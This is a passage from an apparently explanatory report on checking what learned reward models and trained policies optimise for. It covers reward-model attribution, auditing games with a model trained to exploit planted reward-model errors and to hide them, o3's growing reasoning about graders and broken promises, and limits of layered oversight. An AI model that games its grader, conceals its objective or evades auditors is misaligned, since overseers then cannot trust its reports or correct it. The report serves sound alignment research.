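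For a chatbot, the main obstacle is the lack of a trusted reward to compare against. If developers had a correct formula for scoring answers about a lease, they would train on it directly. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in from a large set of human judgements, or comparing many learned rewards and trusting the largest cluster. Either can help, but the rewards in the largest cluster could all share the same mistake, as can happen with ensembles of reward models. The comparison also depends on a sample of moves, and no sample of text covers everything a policy might write.

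### Looking inside a reward model

With access to the parameters, researchers can trace a score back through the network. A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of several thousand numbers, $h$, and calculates the score as

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a fixed list of weights and $b$ a constant. Each layer of the network adds something to $h$, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. This is *attribution*. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides software for it and tested two open reward models, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM, on about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In both, one part of the final layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of the pairs in every category examined.

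Attribution is only an observation, so it doesn't establish where preferences are located. *Patching* is an intervention in which the researcher runs the model on both answers in a pair, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and measures how the score changes. Nadaf did this for three pairs in each model and compared the two rankings of components. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so large contributors were not the components whose replacement changed the score most. In one Skywork pair, the last layer made the largest contribution, but the first layer had the largest patching effect.

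Six pairs are enough to show that attribution can mislead, but not how often it does. The patching results also need careful interpretation, because the rest of the network depends on the first layer. Replacing that layer's output will disturb the score even if the layer has nothing to do with helpfulness.

In a second intervention, Nadaf extracted a direction in the network's internal numbers for each of six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and added different amounts of it to those numbers. Skywork's score rose almost linearly with the amount added. But every slope was between 2.8 and 3 times the concept's alignment with $w$, which is roughly what the formula for $r$ alone would produce if the direction were added near the end of the network. The experiment therefore adds little to what was already known from the weights.

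A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild $h$ from a few active features chosen from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something recognizable. Multiplying a feature's direction by $w$ gives its effect on the score. Nadaf's software includes this method, but he did not run it. Wang and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders in early experiments and had less success finding undesirable features than with their language-model search.

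The best causal evidence comes from editing reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) used a similar encoder to identify features that affect a reward model's score, such as length and confidence, then adjusted $w$ to reduce their influence. Across five reward models, one version of the method raised results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. These gains were larger than those from two methods that retrain the model. Fein and colleagues also removed some biases with a simple linear correction, but it did not work on others, which suggests that not every bias corresponds to one direction. Nadaf lists as an open question whether an edited reward model also produces a better policy.

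*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of six probing tasks, each of which checks whether a reward model's internal representations capture one dimension of preference. Benchmark results correlated strongly with how well language models performed after training. Reward models had difficulty capturing several dimensions at once. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the reward model's score may not depend on it.

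### Checking ArmoRM's 19 labels

ArmoRM appears to need less interpretation than other reward models. It calculates 19 scores, called heads, with labels such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and a small network weights them according to the prompt. If the labels are accurate, an engineer can see directly why an answer scored well.

One independent test of the heads' labels first used 800 pairs from a public dataset of human choices. Only the readability head scored the preferred answer higher at least 65% of the time. The helpfulness head did so 43% of the time and the verbosity head 39%. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 heads met that threshold.

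Neither result is a good test of the labels. A head that measured verbosity perfectly would score below 50% whenever people preferred shorter answers. The helpfulness figure has a similar weakness, because some annotators were choosing the less harmful answer, which is often a refusal. A better test used a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It used only pairs that differed by at least two points on one quality and at most one point on the others. The verbosity head picked the more verbose answer 95% of the time, and the complexity head picked the more complex one 86% of the time, though from only 35 pairs.

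The helpfulness label was less accurate. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, while the safety and engagement heads were right 71% and 72% of the time. The differences are small, but a head that measured helpfulness should have clearly outperformed the others on these pairs. An engineer could not be sure that a high helpfulness score was caused by helpfulness.

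The same test found that a simple classifier could predict each head's score from the network's internal numbers with 74% to 92% accuracy. This isn't evidence that the heads' labels are correct, because ArmoRM calculates the scores directly from those numbers. All of these results are correlational, but a causal test could use the rewriting step from the bias search to make an answer longer without changing anything else, then check whether the verbosity score changes while the others stay the same.

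### Answers that nobody tested

Every method in this section depends on a sample, whether of benchmark answers, rewritten pairs, saved policies or moves. Skalse and colleagues explain that this is a particular problem for rewards because a test set can show that a reward is accurate on one distribution, but optimizing the reward changes that distribution.

Suppose a reward model scores one in 100,000 of the starting policy's answers 12 points too high. A tester who examines 2,000 random answers has a 98% chance of seeing none of the overscored ones. Yet if every answer would otherwise score about 0, the overscored answers make up 62% of the best policy's output under a KL penalty of $\lambda = 1$. Targeted searches are more likely to find such a fault, but only if they cover the kind of answer it affects.

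Christian and colleagues give a small example of how a search can miss a much higher-scoring answer that is only slightly longer than the ones it covers. They scored all 256,000 one-token answers to a question about the greatest thing ever with one reward model, and the best, "LOVE", scored 4.56. They then used the model's gradients to search for answers of two or three tokens. The word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a period after it scored 9.45.

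## Inferring the objective from the trained model

A policy in training tries far more answers than anyone who tests its reward, so the finished model may reveal faults in the reward that direct tests missed. Sometimes an overseer can examine only the model. Outsiders who noticed ChatGPT's goblins, for example, could not see its rewards. Even someone who has the complete reward has reason to infer the objective from the model, because goal misgeneralization or mesa-optimization can leave a policy pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on.

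### Many objectives fit the same behavior

A trained model's behavior can be consistent with more than one objective. An objective that gives every answer the same score is consistent with any behavior, since no policy could do better on it. Mistakes are also ambiguous. A chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong notice period may be optimizing for something other than accuracy, or it may lack the legal knowledge. Two objectives may also favor the same behavior in every situation observed so far.

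Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model pursues high scores and a 90% chance that it pursues what its developers want. Both kinds of model would give the same answers in ordinary tests, so the estimate is still 10% after a million good answers. The overseer then finds a test where the two aims conflict. A model pursuing high scores would take the high-scoring action 80% of the time, and the other kind would take it 10% of the time. Seeing that action once raises the estimate to 47%, and seeing it again in an independent test raises it to 88%.

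*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and adapts its behavior to what it has learned about the grader's preferences. A policy can earn high rewards without representing a grader, as the boat that circled the lagoon presumably did. A reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but it may behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent. More varied training tasks helped the agent that ran past the coin, but they may not help here, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will score well on the new tasks too.

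Varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one programming environment may be useless in the next, but working out what the grader checks can help in both. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. Each halving of its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that would fit training equally well, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

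### A hidden objective with a known answer

To test whether auditors can identify a model's objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They count a model as having an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective across many settings, including settings that were not in its training.

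The researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, favoring an unusual naming style in Python code and penalizing advice to see a doctor. A language model then wrote paper abstracts, company memos, blog posts and other documents that presented these errors as facts. Some cited an invented Oxford study. A model trained on the documents learned about the errors, but its answers exploited them about as often as before.

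In the next stage, the researchers used imitation and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They left the other five out of both the imitation examples and the simulated reward model used for reinforcement learning. At first the model sometimes explained its odd habits correctly when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to.

The finished model exploited the five held-out errors much more often than before, although training had not rewarded this. In another test, the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model error, such as a preference for unnecessary code formatting. When they asked about a different article, the model sometimes used that formatting in its answer. It did so less often when the article describing the preference attributed it to another group, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, instead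 of reward models.

Chocolate, naming styles and medical advice have little in common except that they supposedly affect a reward model's score. The best explanation is therefore that the model learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models rate highly. Models not trained on the documents but given the same later training showed this tendency much less, which suggests that it depended on what the model learned from the documents.

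### How three of four teams found it

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then audited the model. They were to explore freely at first and later be given one odd habit to explain. The model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, which was one of the five held-out errors. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the supposed reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

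Three teams received the model's parameters and samples of its training data. One sample contained 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which were documents about the invented errors. The fourth team could only talk to the model.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and data | Found an internal feature linked to reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
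| 2 | Parameters and data | Listed odd habits, then found a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Drew out mentions of reward models, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal features. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked at which features became active. One of them was also highly active on the invented documents, which led the team straight to the answer. Team 2 took longer to find it. They first chatted with the model and noticed habits such as ending an unrelated response with a film recommendation, then looked for features these habits had in common.

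Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answers, phrased as private notes, and collected hundreds of continuations. Several mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team had also noticed an invented person's name in the reinforcement learning data, and it found the documents slightly sooner by searching for that name. Marks and colleagues think this shortcut is unlikely to exist in a real audit, but the team was already planning to search for reward models and the Oxford study.

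Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the habits. The team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but without the training data it couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained each habit separately. The answer was available from the model, which would describe the Oxford study in detail if someone asked about it by name.

This is good evidence that training data helped, but the comparison involved only four teams, which differed in size and background, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. The researchers had also trained the model to resist questioning, which made Team 4's task harder than auditing an ordinary model might be.

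In a follow-up study of eight techniques, run by people who knew the answer, Marks and colleagues found that Team 1 had not needed to look inside the model, because an ordinary search for documents similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence found the same material. Features were more useful when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. A search based on that recipe returned only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were linked to reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, so they were a cause of the habit. Keyword searches could also find the documents, but mostly when the auditor already suspected what to look for.

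### The open replication and later auditing tools

Anthropic did not release that model, so other researchers couldn't try their own methods on it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) reproduced the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its training data. The replication used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with training on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer exploited more of the errors. The new model also exploited the five held-out errors. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalized less well.

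Two techniques that had sometimes worked on the original model failed on this one. Both use a language model's ability to write in roles other than the assistant's. In the first, the model writes the user's next message, and in the second, it completes a third-person description of the assistant. On the original model, 1.2% and 11.4% of these texts, respectively, revealed information about the reward-model errors. On the replication, both rates were close to zero. An automated interviewer that adapted its questions to the model's answers did no better, even when it was given the secret.

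The researchers had more success when they examined the network's internals, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. They looked at the 20 features most active on the assistant's role marker. One became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, used needless decimals or recommended a film, and also when it read the invented documents. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They didn't run an auditing game, so they can't say whether the feature would have led anyone else to the answer.

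Language models now do much of the auditing, but they still struggle to find hidden behaviors. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which the auditing systems that companies use mostly failed against models trained to resist them. To build a better auditor, Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with a hidden behavior written into their instructions.

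The first two rewards had the same weaknesses as other learned objectives. One scored how concerning the findings looked, and the other was a pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behavior. Auditors trained on them manufactured alarming findings or announced conclusions they had not established. Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and when half of the training used models with nothing to find. The new auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. It also did well on AuditBench models whose behaviors came from training instead of instructions.

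In all these tests, researchers had to plant the answer so that they could grade the audits, but planting it also made the audits easier. Every successful team in the auditing game found documents that stated the model's objective in plain language. Training on a faulty reward doesn't produce such documents. OpenAI's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, for example, but presumably nothing that said a reward favored them. Marks and colleagues warn that some of their techniques may work less well when a behavior has more diffuse causes. The tests also can't show how often audits of ordinary models miss something, because nobody knows the correct answers for those models.

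### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI looked for signs of reward-seeking in o3, a model that nobody had designed to seek reward. The researchers examined the written reasoning of versions of o3 from different points in a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. They counted cases of *metagaming*, or reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. In one example, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code.

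Metagaming became more common during this stage in both capability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning was not the cause in at least one scenario, which involved falsifying a log. There, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

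Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what determines a model's behavior. In the same log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of this stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the released model behaves well for the right reasons or has merely stopped writing down its metagaming. In another scenario, with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

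### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure how reward-seeking a model is without relying on written reasoning. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that values honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then take the same test. If the grader's preferences have no influence, the first copy should be no more inclined than the second to finish the task at all costs. The more the first copy exceeds the second, the more reward-seeking the model is.

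Teaching the claims about the grader through documents is meant to avoid two problems with putting them in the prompt. Because the claims are false and often implausible, a model might disregard them, and a capable model might recognize the description as part of a test.

In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran it on an early and a late version of o3 from the capabilities stage, with about 300 samples per condition:

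| Version of o3 | Broken promises, if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second experiment makes it less likely that the late version was simply more easily influenced by documents of any kind. On 14 coding tests, the documents described trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over training, the model became more likely to side with the grader when the grader and another party disagreed. Its tendency to side with one party over another changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, as in disagreements between users and developers.

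The method also detected training that rewards cheating. The documents shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and shifted the behavior of a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests by 86 points.

These figures measure how strongly behavior depends on what the model has learned about a grader, not how much the model reasons about graders. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of samples but took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader.

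Højmark and colleagues add several reservations. A model may be reward-seeking on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation, so a result applies only to the kind of task tested. The trend over training was stronger in some tests than in others. The documents can also have side effects. Both sets lowered the rate of broken promises in the early version of o3, probably because both discussed honesty at length. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released.

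The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 suits this test because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The replication was one person's course project, and the two models differ in many ways, so the reason for the different result is unclear. If *Physics of RL* is right, the reason may be that Olmo's training was less varied.

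### Tracing how a trait spreads

Comparing versions of a model shows that a trait has become more common but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements, so that developers can correct the cause of a misaligned trait and not just its symptoms. The researchers report that it held up across several reinforcement learning setups.

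*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, approaches the same question with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows a trait, and $w$ the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s) + \operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

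The first term, *selection*, is positive if answers with the trait become more probable. The second, *transmission*, measures any change in the trait itself as it passes from one generation to the next.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention goblins. The reward gives 1 point for playfulness and ignores goblins, but half of the goblin answers are playful, compared with 10% of the rest. Goblin answers therefore earn 0.4 points more on average. If an update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus a tenth of its lead over the average reward, the share of goblin answers rises by

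$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.0036$$

or 0.36 percentage points. If half of all answers mentioned goblins, the same update would add a full point, and if none did, it would add nothing. Transmission is zero here because no answer gains or loses its goblins.

The paper tested this with an artificial trait that was correlated with answer quality but did not appear in the reward. The equation tracked the trait closely across different starting frequencies and correlation strengths. Because the equation is true by definition once both terms are known, the close match mainly shows that researchers can measure the terms during training, not that they can predict a trait's spread in advance. Researchers must also choose which trait to measure. Like OpenAI's goblin audit, the selection term does not show whether the reward favored goblins or playfulness.

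### Training a model to report on itself

When a model is asked why it behaved in a certain way, its answer may be wrong. Ordinary training rewards accurate statements about the world, not about the model itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) describes a way to train for accuracy about the model. The paper adds a role called the *observer* to an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. It uses the same parameters as the assistant, so it has access to the computation that produced the assistant's answer as well as to the text.

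The training used questions whose answers the researchers could check. For some, they sampled five answers from the assistant and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write questions about what the assistant would do. For others, they gave the assistant an instruction hidden from the observer, such as to speak like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behavior. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the observer predicted how the assistant's behavior would change if someone edited the prompt. If the observer predicted a behavior with 60% probability and the assistant showed it in 70% of samples, the error was the squared difference, 0.01. Throughout, extra training kept the assistant close to its original behavior, so that the observer would not learn to describe an outdated version of it.

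The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of problem that were not in its training, including sycophancy, cheating on programming tasks and false claims to have run code. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of misbehavior scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant, without a separate role | 0.877 |
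| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer's lead was largest for sycophancy and for a test of whether irrelevant information about values had shifted the assistant's numerical estimates. It was slightly behind the best alternative on questions about dangerous subjects. The cheating test had only 40 cases, so that result is less certain than the one for sycophancy, which had 1,500. Letting the observer reason before answering did not help overall. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, which was still below its accuracy without reasoning.

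To check whether access to the assistant's computation mattered, the researchers trained two larger models on the same questions and answers. These models scored 0.684 and 0.647. The gap suggests that shared parameters help, but both models did worse than the external model without this training, so their weaknesses may explain part of the gap.

An AUROC of 0.907 would still leave a reviewer with many false alarms if misbehavior were rare. At that AUROC, a threshold might catch 70% of bad answers and wrongly flag 10% of good ones. If one answer in 1,000 were bad, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

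The observer's training also favors questions about what the assistant does over questions about its objective. Researchers can check a prediction about an edited prompt by running the prompt. They can check an explanation of a model's behavior that directly only if they planted the cause themselves, as with the pirate instruction. The observer may be more useful for predicting what the assistant would do if its grader preferred something else, since researchers could compare that prediction with the results of an experiment like the one on o3.

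## What verification finally rests on

Many of these checks use one trained model to examine another. A language model wrote some of the questions that tested the observer's reports, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided which features of an answer counted as biases. People check a learned objective because nobody wrote it down and it is hard to tell what it rewards. The same is true of a checker that is itself a trained model, and if a second trained model checks the first, the second needs checking too. This problem applies to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which graded another model's reviews of proofs.

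A learned checker that catches nine faults in ten is still worth having. But learned checkers can't supply all of the confidence in the system, so some of it has to come from outside the chain of checkers.

### Why judging might be easier than producing

The best reply is that each level may have an easier job than the one below it. Someone who couldn't write a novel can often tell when a novel's plot makes no sense. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) bases a training plan on this idea, called *recursive reward modeling*. People start by judging tasks they can evaluate unaided, and engineers fit a reward model to those judgements and train agents on it. The agents then help people judge a harder task. The engineers fit a new reward model to the assisted judgements, train new agents on it, and repeat.

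If the hardest task is writing a fantasy novel, one helper might summarize the plot while others check the grammar or follow a character's development. Each helper writes far less than the novelist. The regress ends with tasks that people can judge alone, if every hard judgement breaks down into easier ones. This is doubtful for some judgements, since a novel can have a consistent plot, correct grammar and rounded characters and still be dull, much as the medical answers produced by training on rubrics met more criteria while getting worse.

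An outer criterion can also be much simpler than the objective it selects. Nobody has fully explained DiscoRL's update rule, but engineers can measure the game scores that selected it without understanding it. Gershman notes that researchers who learn loss functions usually tie the outer loop to an objective measure of task performance. Without such a measure, the loop could settle on a loss that rates every output as perfect. The regress then stops at a measure that somebody chose, and people still have to ask whether it captures what they want, which the score in CoastRunners did not. The criterion for a reward model is more complex, because it may consist of 100,000 human choices that nobody can summarize.

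### Errors that every level shares

The strongest objection is that some mistakes may look correct at every level. Suppose a reward model has 1,050 faults and each checker catches 90% of the faults it can recognize. If the checkers could recognize every fault and their misses were independent, three levels of checking would leave about one fault. But if the checkers learned from similar data and 50 of the faults look correct to all of them, about 51 would remain.

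| Checker | New faults caught | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 150 |
| Second | 90 | 60 |
| Third | 9 | 51 |

The engineers see only the middle column, which looks like rapid progress towards zero. A fourth checker would find about one more fault and leave the other 50. Training against the checkers makes the faults they all miss more important, because taking away reward for every fault they catch tends to remove those faults and leave the rest.

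Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Engineers tend to choose accurate models as checkers, so two checkers from rival companies may be less independent than they seem. Separating the training data can help. CrossFit did this by using a solver that had not learned from the same documents to score questions.

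### Adding levels of oversight

Checkers can also form a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Every step in this chain has to succeed, whereas when several checkers examine the same answer, only one has to catch the error. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. A chain with fewer steps has fewer chances to fail, but each overseer then has to check a model further above its own ability.

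Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different strengths play games between an overseer and an opponent, then fitted curves to the results to estimate how often a chain would succeed. They measured general strength with Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning about 10 of 11 head-to-head comparisons. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for the game Wargames. The rates were lower still for stronger opponents.

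These are extrapolations from artificial contests, so they don't predict how often oversight would fail at a company, where the model may not be working against its overseer. But the results differ between games, so a good result in debate would not justify relying on the same chain to review reward code.

### Answers kept out of training

One way to stop the regress is to keep some ground truth out of training. Suppose lawyers write and check answers to 400 questions about leases, and the engineers never train on them. A policy's accuracy on these questions doesn't depend on any reward model or judge. The lawyers' time is expensive, though, and every question held back is one fewer to train on. Many tasks also have no answer that people could agree on.

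Such a test loses value once developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose the developers build 50 reward models, train a policy on each, and keep the policy that does best on the 400 questions. If every policy would be right 70% of the time in the long run, their scores on the test will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If these chance variations are independent, the best of the 50 will score around 75%. That policy is no better than the others, and it would score about 70% on new questions.

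New questions don't help if they have the same gap as the old ones. If all the questions concern homes, selection may favor a policy that wrongly applies the rules for homes to shops, and 400 more questions about homes won't reveal the error. Once developers select on a measure, it becomes part of the outer criterion, so it is poor evidence about what that criterion leaves out.

A pass-or-fail test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a faulty policy has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the engineers keep revising it without fixing the fault, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Developers can limit the number of attempts or set aside a final group of questions to use only once, but they then have to accept a bad result if they get one.

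### An evaluator the system can't change

Developers can also put the evaluator, and any records it relies on, beyond the reach of the system being trained. Lenat's protected layer in Eurisko was an early step in this direction.

People also have to check that the barrier exists. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Deliberate attacks can reveal other weaknesses. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

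People have to make every change to a protected evaluator themselves, so it can fall behind as the system improves. A system can also exploit the evaluator without editing it, as the policies that misled reasoning judges did.

### People judging sampled results

People can check a model by looking at what happened after it acted. If it advised tenants on getting out of a lease, reviewers could ask them months later whether they got out and recovered the deposit. This is slower than asking whether the answer reads well, but harder to influence with a pleasing style.

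Ruling out rare faults also takes a large sample. If people examine $n$ randomly chosen results and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 results without a fault, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million.

Large developers have far more material than people can read. Anthropic first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken 77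 people a year.

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. If it caught only half of such cases, it would have found all four just 6% of the time. But earlier searches had already found these incidents, so they may be easier to spot than others. Claude was also reviewing Claude models, so a mistake they share could go unnoticed. People could test the search independently by reading a random few thousand of the transcripts it had cleared, but they would probably miss faults much rarer than one in 1,000.

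### What Annex XI can require

The developer usually holds the secret test, guards the evaluator and draws the sample, so outsiders depend on what the developer writes down or lets them examine.

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their training methods, key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". They don't have to publish the document, but the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request it. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

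If people wrote the reward by hand, the developer could simply copy it into the document. For a reward model, there are several possible entries, and none is sufficient alone:

| Possible entry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The intended goal, such as helpful answers | What the reward model scores highly |
| "The reward model's score, minus a KL penalty" | Everything inside the reward model |
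| The reward model's parameters | Any explanation that a person could read |
| The human comparisons and the instructions for making them | What the reward model learned from them |
| Test results and known biases | Answers that nobody tested |

The word "designed" seems to refer to the intended goal. OpenAI designed its Nerdy reward to encourage a playful personality, and an entry saying so would have been accurate even though the reward tended to favor goblins. The documentation form in the EU's code of practice for these models also seems to accept a general answer. Its sample entry describes a model that learns to predict the next word and is then trained on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful.

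An authority would learn more from all five entries together, along with the weight of each reward signal and the dates when it changed. Annex XI could be read to allow such a request but doesn't clearly require that much detail. The European Commission can also evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. But companies don't usually release the reward model as part of the product, so inspectors would have to know to ask for it, and the developer would have to have kept it.

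### What Anthropic lets METR see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch risks that arise while a company is using a model internally. Testing only the final version is also a poor way to investigate a training objective, because the reward that produced a habit may no longer be in use.

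Evaluators had wider access in a pilot exercise in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. This access helps evaluators infer a model's objective from its behavior.

Companies' own claims about training are harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", but rates it only "somewhat unlikely" that its specific training processes had produced unknown pervasive misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test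 its reasoning but not examine the training.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it shows evaluators some training information that it can't publish because it is commercially sensitive.

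A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives further terms of the access. Six METR researchers have company laptops and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including information about model architectures. Neither this standard of access nor Amodei's pledge mentions reward models, training environments or reward logs, so whether METR can open a reward model depends on whether Anthropic's risk teams can.

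The public may not see the evidence even if METR can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The same reason could well apply to details of a successful reward. METR was able to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

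Gyges argues that METR doesn't deserve that trust as a check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties. They are a reason to want more than one evaluator, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

### What OpenAI lets its assessors see

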